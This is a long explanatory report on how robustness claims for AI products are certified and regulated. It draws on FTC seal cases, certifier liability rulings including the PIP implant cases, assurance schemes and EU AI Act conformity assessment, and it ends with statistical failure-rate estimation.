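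| When did it look? | Today's date | The date of the test and of each later check |
| Who did the work? | "Independent experts" | A named laboratory with experience of attacking image classifiers |
| Who paid? | No answer | The supplier, for a fee that didn't depend on the result |
| What ends the certificate? | Nothing | Retraining, a failed retest or a fixed expiry date |

The seller usually pays for certification, and that alone doesn't discredit the result. Whether the seller could influence what the certifier tested or published matters more. The FTC alleged that Evolv had done so with its "fully independent" report.

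### ControlScan: seals with little behind them

ControlScan, a company in Atlanta, began selling security and privacy seals to online shops in about October 2005. Each seal showed the current date and a picture, such as a padlock or a shield. Shoppers who clicked on a seal saw a window describing what ControlScan said it had verified. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief*, ControlScan had in many cases checked little or nothing about how those shops protected their customers' information.

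| Seal | What ControlScan told shoppers | What it did in many instances, according to the FTC |
|---|---|---|
| Business Background Reviewed | Their personal information was safe with the site | Checked the company's address, ownership and domain registration |
| Registered Member | The site was working towards the payment card industry's security standard | Gave the seal to sites that had failed its security scan |
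| Privacy Protected | It had reviewed the site's privacy statement and practices | Gave the seal to sites that posted a privacy policy, without reviewing their practices |
| Privacy Reviewed | It reviewed the privacy policies of companies in the programme | Gave the seal to sites that hadn't posted a policy |

To display ControlScan's better security seal, Verified Secure, a shop had to pass an electronic scan of its website. If the scan found an actual or potential severe vulnerability, the shop could instead display the Registered Member seal, which showed a prize ribbon, for as long as it liked. ControlScan didn't check whether the shop was fixing the problem. It stated in the pop-up window that its tool "actively searches this website for thousands of known vulnerabilities", but didn't disclose that the search had found one.

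The date stamps were also misleading. They changed every day, and on most of the seals the date appeared beside the word "verified". But ControlScan scanned Verified Secure and Registered Member sites only once a week, and it often never rechecked sites with the other three seals. The FTC challenged Verified Secure only over the date, so even a seal backed by a real test can deceive people about when the test took place.

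ControlScan settled in 2010 without admitting the allegations. The FTC's *Stipulated Final Judgment and Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* permanently bars it from misrepresenting how or how often anyone verifies a company's privacy or security protections. ControlScan also had to write to every company that had received one of the five seals since the start of 2007, telling it to remove any seal except Verified Secure. The FTC suspended the order's $750,000 judgment because ControlScan couldn't pay. Its founder gave up $102,000 in a separate settlement.

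The complaint suggests that the issuer of an AI seal must do the checks the seal implies, as often as the seal implies. A firm that only reads a supplier's documents shouldn't issue a padlock seal labelled "Robustness Verified". If the weapons filter fails an attack test, the tester shouldn't offer the supplier a "Robustness Partner" badge that shoppers will mistake for a pass.

The FTC sued ControlScan and not the shops, but that is little reassurance for an AI vendor. A vendor that displays a badge is making a claim to its own buyers, and it would struggle to say it was deceived if it received the badge after failing a test.

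### TRUSTe: the reviews that didn't happen

TRUSTe, which ran a much better-known privacy seal programme, told the public that it recertified every company with a seal each year. Those reviews were supposed to catch changes in the companies' privacy policies or business models. In November 2014 the FTC alleged that TRUSTe had skipped them more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe said it regretted not living up to its own standards, according to Fox Business' *FTC says firm that offered online privacy certificates didn't check compliance*.

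The FTC also accused TRUSTe of letting websites describe it as a nonprofit after it had become a for-profit business. People might reasonably trust a nonprofit's seal more than one from a company that depends on fees from the businesses it certifies, so the certifier's status can matter as much as its methods.

TRUSTe paid $200,000. The final order, which the FTC approved in 2015, bars TRUSTe from misrepresenting its certification process or corporate status, and from giving clients the means to mislead others about them, such as inaccurate wording for their websites. A robustness certifier that sends its clients a press kit with the words "certified unhackable" would risk similar FTC action.

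A certifier that issues a seal for an AI product has to carry out the reviews it promises, but even annual reviews done on time may be too infrequent. If the supplier retrains its filter every month and the certifier returns once a year, eleven of the year's twelve models go on sale without an outside check. The certificate should therefore lapse when the model changes, unless the certifier has tested the new version or shown that the change doesn't affect the result.

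### When a certifier answers to buyers in the United States

A regulator can act against a certifier without finding an injured customer. Someone who relied on the seal and wants compensation has a harder task, because they usually have no contract with the certifier.

The leading American case is the California Court of Appeal's *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp* (1969). Hanberry bought a pair of shoes with the seal of Hearst's magazine *Good Housekeeping*. She alleged that she slipped on her vinyl kitchen floor the same day and was severely injured. The magazine had told readers "We satisfy ourselves that products advertised in Good Housekeeping are good ones". According to Hanberry, Hearst had either not tested the shoes or tested them carelessly.

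The trial judge dismissed her claims against Hearst, but the appeal court revived the claim for negligent misrepresentation (a false statement made without reasonable care). It reasoned that Hearst had lent its reputation to the shoes to help sell them, so it owed buyers ordinary care in issuing its seal. The court didn't decide whether Hearst had been careless, because the case hadn't reached trial.

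An AI certifier might raise the same defences as Hearst. Hearst argued that "good ones" was only an opinion. The court held that Hearst could be liable for careless opinions as well as careless statements of fact, because it had presented itself as a disinterested expert. A shoe shop might have succeeded with the same argument. Hearst also pointed out that its seal promised only a replacement or refund, but the court held that this promise didn't limit what it might owe for an injury.

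The court refused to let Hanberry sue Hearst for breach of warranty or under strict liability, which doesn't require carelessness. It reasoned that Hearst had at most implied that it tested samples, so it shouldn't be liable for a single badly made pair of shoes. That reason is weaker for software, because every copy of a model has the same weights and testing one copy is close to testing them all. But the court also wanted to limit these forms of liability to companies that make or supply products, which a certifier doesn't do.

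An endorsement still has to convey something definite to support a legal claim. *Levay v. AARP, Inc* (Tushnet, 2019) describes a case about insurance advertisements that carried the name of AARP, an American organisation for older people. The plaintiffs said they took its endorsement to mean that the policies were the best for seniors, but the court found "best" too vague to support a claim. A claim over a badge reading "Trusted AI" might fail for the same reason, while one over a badge reading "Tested against printed-glasses attacks" would not.

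Liability under *Hanberry* also requires physical harm. In *Leining v. Foster Poultry Farms, Inc.* (California Court of Appeal, 2021), a shopper paid extra for chicken with the "American Humane Certified" logo and alleged that the birds had lived no better than others. She sued the certifier for negligence and lost because her only harm was the higher price.

Leining then tried a second ground for liability, which California allows for purely financial losses. Only a limited group of people whose transactions the certifier meant to influence can use it, and the logo was aimed at anyone who bought chicken. The court compared two cases against credit rating agencies. Investors who relied on ratings available to the general public had lost, while a pension fund could sue over ratings of investments that only two narrow categories of buyer were allowed to buy.

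Under these rules, someone who bought a face-recognition lock because of a laboratory's seal, and was then injured by a burglar who fooled the lock, might have a claim against the laboratory. The marketplace that lost $3 million because its filter let knives through probably couldn't sue the issuer of a badge on the supplier's public website. It would have a better chance if the tester had written a report specifically to help that marketplace decide whether to buy. Courts in other states may set different limits on who can sue.

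The trial judge in *Leining* also noted that Leining had cited no case in which a producer met a third party's standards but was liable because someone considered those standards lax. A vendor that passes an easy test may therefore be fairly safe from a complaint about the test's quality, as long as it doesn't describe the test as hard. The vendor has less protection under the FTC's net-impression rule.

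### The breast implant cases in Europe

European courts have dealt with a certifier that did visit the factory but missed a fraud. The French company PIP made breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. Its German certifier, TÜV Rheinland, was acting as a notified body under the EU's medical device rules. Between 1998 and 2008, TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times, always by appointment, and never inspected its business records or ordered an examination of the implants.

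Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed in 2012. By then PIP was insolvent, so she sued its certifier, TÜV Rheinland, for €40,000, arguing that checking PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have exposed the fraud. German judges asked the EU's highest court what the certifier's duties were.

In *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a notified body has no general duty to make surprise visits, examine devices or read business records. But it must be alert, and once it has evidence that a device may not meet the requirements, it must take all the steps needed to find out whether the certificate can stand. The court's press release, *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017), adds that a notified body's work is meant to protect the device's end users. Whether those users can claim compensation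 depends on national law.

Schmitt lost when her case returned to Germany. French courts eventually reached a different result on the same company's audits. A commercial court in Toulon found the certifier responsible in 2013, an appeal court reversed that decision, and France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, annulled the reversal in 2018 (Paris Court of Appeal, 2021).

The Aix-en-Provence Court of Appeal (2021) found that TÜV Rheinland had missed an obvious mismatch, over several years, between the amount of gel PIP bought from its only authorised supplier and the number of implants PIP made. Noticing the mismatch should have led to surprise inspections, which would have revealed the gel that PIP hid before each annual audit. The court ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay €3,000 to each plaintiff, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021).

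In May 2023 the Cour de cassation (2023) agreed that PIP's purchases were a warning sign. The company had bought no authorised gel in 2004. The court also criticised auditors from TÜV Rheinland's French sister company, who had played down the problems they found, recommended keeping the certification and grown steadily closer to PIP. It accepted that women, including those outside the EU, could claim for the anxiety of living with the implants.

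These rulings didn't make the certifier responsible for everything PIP sold. In a companion case, the Cour de cassation found that a lower court had contradicted itself by blaming the certifier for implants sold from April 2001. The lower court had itself said that the fraud began in late 2002 and that the auditors should have spotted the figures in November 2004.

Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP défectueuses* reported the 2023 rulings as final confirmation of the certifier's responsibility. TÜV Rheinland, the certifier, called them "another step" in *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), noting that the court had annulled all or part of the earlier judgments and sent the dispute to an appeal court in Lyon. The company also stressed that criminal courts had found it was a victim of PIP's fraud, and that its job was to verify PIP's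 procedures, not to test finished implants.

Both points are true, but they don't explain why nobody compared two numbers. French courts have continued in the same direction. *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, 2025) cites two 2024 rulings that the certifier could be liable for failing to make inspections that might have exposed the defect. The sums can also exceed €3,000. In February 2023 the appeal court in Aix awarded 13 women an average of €16,555 each, according to their lawyers, quoted in *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (Reuters, 2023).

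An AI auditor could face a similar mismatch. Suppose the weapons filter's supplier says it checks a million photos a day, classifying each by a vote over 10,000 noisy copies. By the earlier estimate, that takes about 160 graphics cards. If the supplier's bills show that it rents four, it can't be running the classifier it describes. An auditor that saw those bills and asked no questions would be in much the same position as TÜV Rheinland.

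The duty to be alert probably extends to notified bodies that assess AI systems under the AI Act. It is less certain to apply to issuers of voluntary seals, because no law makes protecting users the purpose of their work.

### Marks and approvals on the EU blacklist

The EU's rules on unfair practices towards consumers normally require a regulator to show that a practice would affect the average consumer's decisions. The European Union (2005) also drew up a blacklist of practices that are unfair "in all circumstances", so the regulator only has to show that the company did what the list describes. Four of the entries concern certificates and similar claims:

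- claiming to have signed a code of conduct when the company hasn't
- displaying a trust mark or quality mark without the necessary authorisation
- claiming that a public or other body has endorsed a code of conduct when it hasn't
- claiming that a public or private body has approved a product or company when it hasn't, or making a true claim of this kind without complying with the terms of the approval.

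The second half of the last entry is the easiest to overlook. Suppose a laboratory approves a home camera's face recognition on condition that the maker stops displaying the laboratory's badge after any retraining. If the maker retrains the model and leaves the badge on the box, it breaks the rule, even though the approval was real and the new model may be better.

Since September 27, 2026, stricter EU rules have required a sustainability label to be either set up by a public authority or based on a qualifying certification scheme, as Cooley's *Empowering Consumers for the Green Transition Directive* (2026) explains. The current text of the European Union's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005) requires such a scheme to publish its terms, consult experts, admit any trader that can comply, and suspend or withdraw the label from traders that don't. The body that monitors compliance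 must be independent of both the trader and the scheme's owner.

These rules probably don't cover a badge for robustness alone, because they apply only to labels about environmental or social characteristics. They might well cover a "responsible AI" badge that includes a promise of fair treatment for different groups. Either way, the conditions are a good model for an AI seal, and ControlScan's programme would have failed several of them.

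### What AI vendors can show today

Four kinds of outside assurance are likely to appear on an AI vendor's website. They differ most in whether they require anyone to attack the model.

| Assurance | What the outside body examines | Adversarial robustness |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | How an organisation manages its AI work | No required attack or minimum score |
| SOC 2 report | A service provider's controls over its systems and data | Covered only if the provider's controls include it |
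| EU cybersecurity certificate under the EUCC scheme | A specific product, against a written security target | Covered only if the target includes it |
| AIUC-1 certificate | An AI agent and the company's safeguards around it | Outside testing required, repeated during the year |

#### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews through which an organisation controls its AI work. Separate certification bodies issue the certificates, not the standards organisation ISO. Their auditors check whether the company has assessed its risks, planned how to test its models and followed its own procedures.

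The standard is useful because many robustness claims go wrong through bad management, as when a supplier retrains a model without telling the marketing team. But suppliers set their own targets, so one could in principle record that its filter has 40% certified accuracy, document its decision to accept the risk, and keep its certificate.

Under the international rules for bodies that certify management systems, clients may not put the certification mark on a product or use it in a way that suggests the product itself conforms. A camera maker that prints an ISO/IEC 42001 badge on its packaging is therefore probably breaking the terms of its certificate, which could bring it under the EU blacklist.

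#### SOC 2 reports

SOC 2 comes from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. An accounting firm examines a service provider's controls, such as who can log in to its computers and how it approves software changes. Every report covers security, and the provider can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report assesses the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also assesses whether they worked over a period, often three to twelve months.

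A SOC 2 examination produces an accountant's opinion, not a certificate, so "SOC 2 certified" is loose wording. The opinion can be unfavourable, and a Type 2 report lists the tests in which a control failed. A logo on a website shows none of this, so a buyer should ask for the report. Providers usually share it only with customers and serious prospects. This might help a buyer who later sues the accountant under the rule in *Leining*, because the report's readers are a much smaller group than the general public.

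A SOC 2 examination can show that outsiders couldn't easily have replaced the weapons filter's model on the supplier's servers, but it normally wouldn't test the filter on altered photos of knives. The supplier could add a control such as "we test every release against adversarial examples". The accountant would then check that the tests took place, which doesn't establish that the filter did well in them.

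#### EU cybersecurity certificates

The EUCC, the first certification scheme under the EU's Cybersecurity Act, has operated since February 2025. It builds on the Common Criteria, a long-established international method for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards. A laboratory examines a particular version of a product for weaknesses an attacker could exploit, so this certificate is closer than the first two to what a buyer of "certified" AI probably expects.

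A certificate's coverage depends on the security target, a document that describes the product, the threats it should resist and its security functions. If the target for a face-recognition lock covers encrypted storage and protected updates but not disguises, the lock can receive a valid certificate even if printed glasses easily fool it. Buyers should read the target before the certificate because it is the closest thing the certification scheme has to a threat model.

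#### AIUC-1 and insurance

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up that launched publicly in 2025, pairs its AIUC-1 standard for AI agents with insurance. The standard covers areas including security, safety, reliability and data protection. Unlike the other three, it specifically requires outsiders to test adversarial robustness, including resistance to jailbreaks and prompt injection, at least every quarter.

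Those tests provide evidence about known attacks, not a mathematical certificate. If an agent resists 1,000 independent attempts, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of similar attempts would succeed. An agent that changes weekly can also go through a dozen versions between quarterly tests.

An insurer that accepts a badly tested agent may have to pay for the damage, so it has a stronger incentive to check the testing than the certifiers in most schemes. ControlScan, for example, had little to lose when a shop with its seal leaked customers' data. A low payout limit or a long list of exclusions weakens the insurer's incentive by reducing its share of the risk. A company that sells both the standard and the insurance also has a commercial reason to approve customers.

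The policy may not protect a buyer, because ordinary liability insurance pays only what the vendor legally owes. Even $10 million of cover wouldn't normally raise the $200,000 liability cap in the marketplace's contract.

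## Conformity assessment of robustness under the EU AI Act

Certificates from outside bodies are usually voluntary. But once the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems apply, a provider won't be able to sell such a system in the EU without a conformity assessment that covers robustness.

The weapons filter is probably outside these rules, because the Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include screening marketplace listings. The list does include systems that detect prohibited behaviour in exams. Suppose the filter's supplier adapts the classifier to monitor students by camera during exams and alert staff when it detects a phone. A student might try to defeat this system with a phone case whose printed pattern makes the classifier label the phone as a calculator.

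### When the rules start

EU lawmakers originally planned to apply most of the high-risk rules from August 2026. They postponed them in July 2026, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, appears in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). It sets two dates:

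- December 2, 2027, for the uses listed in Annex III, such as biometrics, education, recruitment and law enforcement
- August 2, 2028, for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices, toys and lifts.

The Annex I date applies to AI that is itself a product covered by the laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, if the product must undergo third-party assessment. Industrial machinery is no longer in this group. The Commission must instead write equivalent AI requirements into the EU's machinery rules, to apply by August 2, 2028.

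Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. If the supplier sells its first exam monitor in November 2027, it can keep selling that model without an assessment. It's unclear whether retraining the classifier would count as a significant change. Even without such a change, providers of systems intended for public authorities, probably including many state schools, must comply by August 2, 2030.

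### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

The table summarises the European Commission's *Article 15* text, with examples for the exam monitor.

| Paragraph | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance throughout the lifecycle | It still finds phones after two years of updates |
| 2 | The Commission must encourage benchmarks and methods of measurement | A recognised test for exam monitors may follow |
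| 3 | The instructions for use must declare the accuracy levels and metrics | The share of phones it finds |
| 4 | The system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies | Dim light, a dirty lens or a broken camera |
| 5 | The system must resist unauthorised people who try to alter its use, outputs or performance | The patterned phone case |

Paragraph 4 includes backups as one way to achieve robustness. It also covers systems that keep learning after sale, whose mistakes can distort what they learn next. For example, if the exam monitor learned only from alerts that staff had reviewed, it would never learn from the phones it missed.

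Paragraph 5 requires the provider, where appropriate, to take measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples, poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, attacks on confidentiality and "model flaws".

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) links paragraph 4 to research on natural disturbances and paragraph 5 to research on deliberate attacks. In the Act's terms, a certificate against adversarial examples is therefore mainly evidence of cybersecurity, although researchers and vendors call it robustness.

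The same certificate covers accidental changes within its radius, but few everyday faults are that small. Dimming a 224-by-224-pixel mid-grey photo by 10% changes it by an ℓ2 distance of about 19, far outside a certified radius of 1.

Nolte and colleagues also read paragraph 4 as stricter than paragraph 5, because it requires a system to be "as resilient as possible" rather than just "resilient". They suggest the wording differs because providers have more control over faults than over attackers. That explanation is plausible, but the difference may not matter much in practice. Both duties depend on the state of the art, and the Act accepts that some risk will remain.

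Nolte and colleagues suggest identifying weaknesses specific to AI by asking whether they would disappear if a system with hand-written rules replaced the model. A stolen administrator password would still work, so it is an ordinary security problem, while the patterned phone case might not, so it is probably an AI problem.

### What the Act leaves undefined

Article 15 sets no minimum score and does not define robustness. *Lost in Vagueness* argues that the term means little until the provider has specified which aspect of performance must stay stable and under which changes.

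The paper compares two studies that used similar networks to detect disease in medical images. One team tested a kidney cancer classifier against six kinds of adversarial attack. The other trained a tuberculosis classifier on X-rays from a Chinese hospital and tested it on American X-rays. Both teams studied robustness, but neither team's result could replace the other's.

Nolte and colleagues also note that the Act requires "consistent" performance without explaining how much variation is acceptable, and that it regulates whole systems while most research measures models. They conclude that a provider must assess each component and then combine the results, which is difficult when one component's failure affects another. An encrypted video feed, for instance, makes it much harder for a student to alter individual pixels but does nothing about the phone case.

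Until standards fill these gaps, providers have to make the choices themselves and be able to defend them.

### Risk management, metrics and testing

The procedure starts with risk management under Article 9. The provider identifies foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. It then reduces them until it judges the remaining risk acceptable, and repeats this throughout the system's life.

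Article 9 also requires the provider to test the system before sale against metrics and probabilistic thresholds it has defined in advance. The exam monitor's provider might use the following plan (the thresholds are invented).

| Risk | Metric | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Dim light hides a phone | Share of phones found at half the normal light | 85% |
| A camera fails | Time until staff receive a warning | 10 seconds |
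| A student disguises a phone | Share found among 500 phones disguised by hired testers | 75% |
| Someone alters the video feed | Certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 1 | 60% |
| An innocent student faces an accusation | Share of alerts that are correct | 95% |

If certified accuracy is only 55%, the provider should improve the system or explain in its risk assessment why a figure below the threshold is acceptable, for example because encryption already protects the feed. It shouldn't simply lower the threshold to 50%.

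The choice of metric can make a weak system look strong. Nolte and colleagues note that researchers often measure robustness as the drop in accuracy between normal and disturbed inputs. By that measure, a model that falls from 60% to 55% in dim light is more robust than one that falls from 90% to 80%, although the first model is less accurate in both conditions. Reporting accuracy in both conditions avoids the problem.

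*Lost in Vagueness* makes a similar point about types of error. The provider of a shoplifting detector may tolerate false alarms to catch more thieves. In an exam room, a false alarm could get a student disqualified, so the provider has good reason to care more about whether alerts are correct.

Robustness test results go into the technical documentation required by Article 11 and Annex IV. It describes the test data and metrics, explains why the metrics suit the system, and includes dated and signed test reports. The provider must keep it for ten years after the system goes on the market. Smaller companies may use a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept.

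### What the provider must declare

Article 15(3) covers only accuracy, but Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested and that customers can expect. The instructions must also describe any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect those levels.

Market surveillance authorities can test a declared level by obtaining samples of the product, even under a cover identity, and examining them. Suppose the provider declares in the exam monitor's instructions that the monitor finds 85% of visible phones at half the normal light. An authority films 400 phones in those conditions, and the monitor finds 300, or 75%. If the declared figure were right, a result below about 81% would be rare.

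The provider could still reply that the authority had placed the phones too far away, so stating the test conditions precisely protects both sides. A useful declaration gives the camera's resolution, its distance from the desks, the light level and the kinds of phone tested. For certified accuracy, it also needs the norm, radius, test set and model version.

Describing a system only as "highly robust" would be hard to defend. Some providers may do so because Article 13 doesn't expressly require a number for robustness, but Article 9 already required them to test against defined thresholds. A provider that gives incorrect or misleading information to an authority asking for those test results can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover.

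Students may read the declaration too, because providers of most Annex III systems must register them in a public EU database and include the electronic instructions for use. Students could learn from an exam monitor's entry that the monitor performs worse with patterned phone cases. The provider can reduce the risk that they exploit this by describing the type of weakness without publishing a pattern that works against the monitor.

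### Who carries out the assessment

Article 43 determines whether the provider can assess its own system.

| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics | The provider |
| Biometric systems in Annex III | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications; otherwise a notified body |
| Annex I products | Whoever the product's own safety law requires, often a notified body |

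The exam monitor's provider carries out its own conformity assessment under Annex VI. It checks its quality management system, reviews the technical documentation against the Act's requirements, and confirms that its development process and monitoring plan match that documentation. Nobody outside the company has to test the system against attacks or review the documentation before the system is sold.

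Under Annex VII, a notified body examines the quality management system and the documentation, and can ask for more evidence or further tests. If the provider's tests don't satisfy it, the notified body must carry out adequate tests itself. It can get access to the trained model if other ways of checking have failed. Its certificates last up to four years for Annex III systems and five for Annex I products, and the provider can apply to renew them.

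Police, immigration and asylum authorities use some biometric systems. For those, the market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place.

For products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, the assessment under those laws must include the AI Act's requirements. Some of those laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards. The Digital Omnibus keeps that option, but only if the manufacturer has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. A missing robustness standard could therefore force a manufacturer to use a notified body even if every other standard were ready.

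The Digital Omnibus is also meant to prevent a shortage of assessors. Notified bodies that already assess products such as medical devices, and have met certain conditions on independence and expertise, can assess the AI in those products. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by January 28, 2028.

### Declaration, CE marking and monitoring

After a successful assessment, the provider signs the declaration of conformity and adds the CE marking found on many products sold in the EU. Software can carry a digital marking if users can find it easily.

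If a notified body took part in the assessment, its four-digit identification number must follow the CE marking and appear in any promotional material that mentions the marking. Schools comparing exam-monitoring systems will normally see the marking without a number, because the providers assessed the systems themselves. An advertisement that described such a system as "EU-approved" would be misleading.

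After sale, the provider must collect and analyse data on how the system performs. The Commission must publish guidance, including a template for the monitoring plan, by September 2, 2027. The provider must report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days of learning of them, and correct or withdraw a system that no longer complies.

A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. A modification is substantial if it changes the system's purpose, or if it affects compliance and the provider didn't plan for it in the original assessment. If retraining cuts the share of disguised phones that the system detects from 76% to 50%, the provider will probably need a new assessment. A system that continues to learn after sale doesn't need a new assessment for changes that the provider specified in advance and documented. For example, the provider could plan to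 retrain the system monthly as long as every new version meets the original thresholds.

### The state of the standards

Harmonised standards could set out how providers should choose metrics and thresholds. The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to write separate specifications for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The original deadline was April 30, 2025.

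Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet on a Luxembourg government website, reports that by July 2026 CEN and CENELEC had published EN 18286, on quality management. Standards on risk management, cybersecurity, conformity assessment and the accuracy of computer vision were still in development.

The data sheet lists no separate European robustness standard. *Lost in Vagueness* described a planned "trustworthiness framework" that would include robustness, but the drafts listed under that name deal with logging, transparency and human oversight. The list includes only major projects, so smaller robustness projects may exist.

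The cybersecurity standard is further along. CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft numbered prEN 18282, was written to support Article 15(5). It includes clauses on choosing relevant attacks, the attacker's assumed knowledge, adversarial testing and acceptance criteria. If a technique isn't reasonably attainable, the provider can use another measure and justify it in the technical documentation. The draft does not guarantee protection against every attack.

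The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation". The AI Act's wording is wider and covers any input designed to make the model fail. A bold pattern on a phone case is too large a change for the draft's definition, although it might fall under the draft's broader term "model evasion". The final text should make clear that larger changes are covered, since providers may otherwise test only the small ones that researchers find convenient.

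iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, a catalogue entry, shows that the draft entered its public enquiry in May 2026 and lists January 12, 2027, as the publication date. CEN and CENELEC (2025) had adopted an exceptional fast track for delayed AI standards. If the enquiry goes well, they can skip the formal vote and leave comments for the next version. This saves time, but the first edition could contain faults that experts have already pointed out.

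### What ISO/IEC 24029 offers

In the meantime, providers can use ISO/IEC 24029, an international series on the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 describes three kinds of assessment. Statistical methods measure how far performance falls, formal methods provide mathematical proofs, and empirical methods rely on experiments and expert judgement. Part 2 covers formal methods, so it is the closest match for a provider with a mathematical certificate. *Lost in Vagueness* expected a planned third part to address adversarial attacks and changes in the data.

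The series can help a provider explain why it chose a method. But according to the paper, it is too general to help providers choose the disturbances, tests and thresholds that suit their system. It also covers only neural networks. As of late 2025, the EU had adopted Part 1 as a European document but not Part 2.

*Lost in Vagueness* proposes adding standards for particular fields, such as healthcare, and a regularly updated collection of good methods. This would suit robustness better than one standard for all AI. But writing more standards would take time, and the general ones are already late. The collection of methods could be ready sooner, but following it wouldn't give providers the legal benefit of a harmonised standard.

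### What presumption of conformity gives a provider

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers can rely on that benefit, called presumption of conformity, only after a standard is cited in the EU's Official Journal, not as soon as CEN and CENELEC publish it. The Commission first reviews each standard against the Act and, if satisfied, submits it for citation.

A provider that follows a cited standard doesn't have to prove separately that it meets the requirements the standard covers. An authority that disagrees has to show why. For biometric systems, following the standards can also let the provider avoid using a notified body.

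The presumption of conformity covers only the requirements that the standard addresses. Following a cybersecurity standard, for example, doesn't establish that an exam monitor works in dim light. An authority can also rebut the presumption by showing that the provider didn't follow the standard. Article 82 lets authorities demand corrective measures when a system presents a risk, even if it fully complies with the Act.

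The presumption of conformity also doesn't establish any particular certified accuracy, so a vendor that follows the harmonised standard shouldn't claim on that basis that its system has been proved robust. Harmonised standards are voluntary, and a provider can use another method if it can show that its system meets the Act's requirements.

### Routes through other cybersecurity laws

Two other EU laws can simplify part of the assessment. One is the Cybersecurity Act. Under Article 42 of the AI Act, a system with a certificate or statement of conformity from a suitable Cybersecurity Act scheme is presumed to meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, but only as far as the certificate or statement covers them. For an EUCC certificate, that coverage depends on the security target.

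Nolte and colleagues point out that the Cybersecurity Act treats both accidents and attacks as cybersecurity problems, while the AI Act places accidents under robustness. It would be unwise to rely on a Cybersecurity Act certificate to show compliance with the robustness requirement in Article 15(4) of the AI Act, because Article 42 refers only to cybersecurity.

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for connected hardware and software. Its main obligations start on December 11, 2027, nine days after the Annex III date. The Digital Omnibus confirms in the AI Act that a high-risk system covered by both laws can meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements by meeting those of the Cyber Resilience Act. However, the provider's declaration under the Cyber Resilience Act must demonstrate the level of protection that Article 15 requires, so the exam monitor's provider would still have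 to deal with the phone case.

This route also doesn't cover accuracy or paragraph 4. It isn't available for medical devices, which the Cyber Resilience Act excludes, and a purely web-based service may fall outside that law too.

### A fixed limit on failures

None of these routes sets an acceptable failure rate. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl propose that public authorities set one, as in aviation, where a critical function may fail no more than about once in a billion hours.

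The procedure has two stages. First, an authority sets the acceptable failure probability and the range of input changes the system must handle. Then sampling produces an upper bound on the system's failure rate, and the system passes only if that bound is within the limit. After a material update, the developer repeats the test against the same limit.

Levy and Perl argue that developers shouldn't set the limit, because it is a judgement about how much risk society accepts. Article 9 currently leaves such limits largely to the provider. Harmonised standards or common specifications could eventually include official limits, but Levy and Perl know of no major jurisdiction that has set them.

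They also show how to divide a total limit among different faults. For each fault, the developer multiplies how often it occurs by how often the system fails when it does. Suppose the exam monitor has these invented rates:

| Fault | Share of the time it occurs | Failure rate when it occurs | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glare | 5% | 0.4% | 0.02% |
| Smudged lens | 1% | 3% | 0.03% |
| Sensor noise | 100% | 0.05% | 0.05% |
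| Total | | | 0.10% |

The system would barely meet a limit of 0.1%. Ordinary sensor noise causes half the failures, so reducing that noise would help more than improving the monitor's handling of smudges.

#### How RoMA estimates the rate

Levy and Perl use a method called RoMA, short for Robustness Measurement and Assessment. It needs no access to the model's internal workings.

1. The software takes a photo that the classifier gets right and makes many randomly altered copies, all within the permitted range.
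2. It runs the classifier on each copy and records its confidence in the most likely wrong label.
3. It checks whether those confidence values follow a normal distribution, using the Anderson-Darling test. If they don't, it rescales them with a formula called the Box-Cox transformation and checks again.
4. From their average and spread, it calculates how often the wrong label's confidence would exceed a chosen level.

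A related method, gRoMA, repeats this for a random sample of photos from one category, such as phones. It averages the results and uses Hoeffding's inequality to add a margin for sampling error.

Suppose that across altered copies of one phone photo, the wrong label "calculator" has an average confidence of 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.08. A copy fails if that confidence is above 0.50, which is 3.75 standard deviations above the average. Under a normal distribution, about 9 in 100,000 altered copies would fail.

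The software might reach that figure from 1,000 copies with no failures. Counting alone would show only that the rate is probably below 0.3%, or 300 in 100,000. The much lower estimate depends on rare values following the same bell curve as common ones. The Anderson-Darling test can't establish this, because it has almost no data on such rare values. Levy and Perl acknowledge that sampling could miss a narrow group of dangerous inputs and certify an unsafe system.

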